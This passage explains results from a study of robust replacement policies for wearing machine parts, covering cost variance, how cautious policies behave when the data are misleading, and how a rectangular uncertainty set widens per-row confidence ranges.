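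The lower standard deviation for fragile parts is less attractive than it sounds, because much of the reduction probably comes from leaving machines broken, which keeps costs steady. The robust policies replaced fragile parts less often, and the most cautious ones never replaced them. Replacement is a close call even for an owner who knows the true probabilities, because a new part costs 17 and saves about 14.6 on average in its first month compared with leaving the failed part in place.

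When the data were misleading, caution helped because the data were too optimistic and the robust policies offset this by assuming faster wear. Shahri Majarshin and colleagues did not test data that made the part look too fragile, where the same caution would add to the error. For fragile parts, the usual 95% level was too cautious even when the data were too optimistic.

Making the uncertainty set rectangular enlarged it. One of the sets limits how badly all the rows of transition probabilities together may fit the data. With 15 free probabilities, the 95% limit on the usual test statistic is about 25. To make the set rectangular, the method lets each row use the whole 25. The row for the state just before failure has only one free probability, so a limit of 3.8 would give 95% confidence for that row alone. Using 25 instead makes its range about two and a half times as wide. More data shrinks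 all these ranges, and with 50,000 observations the robust and nominal policies had nearly the same costs.
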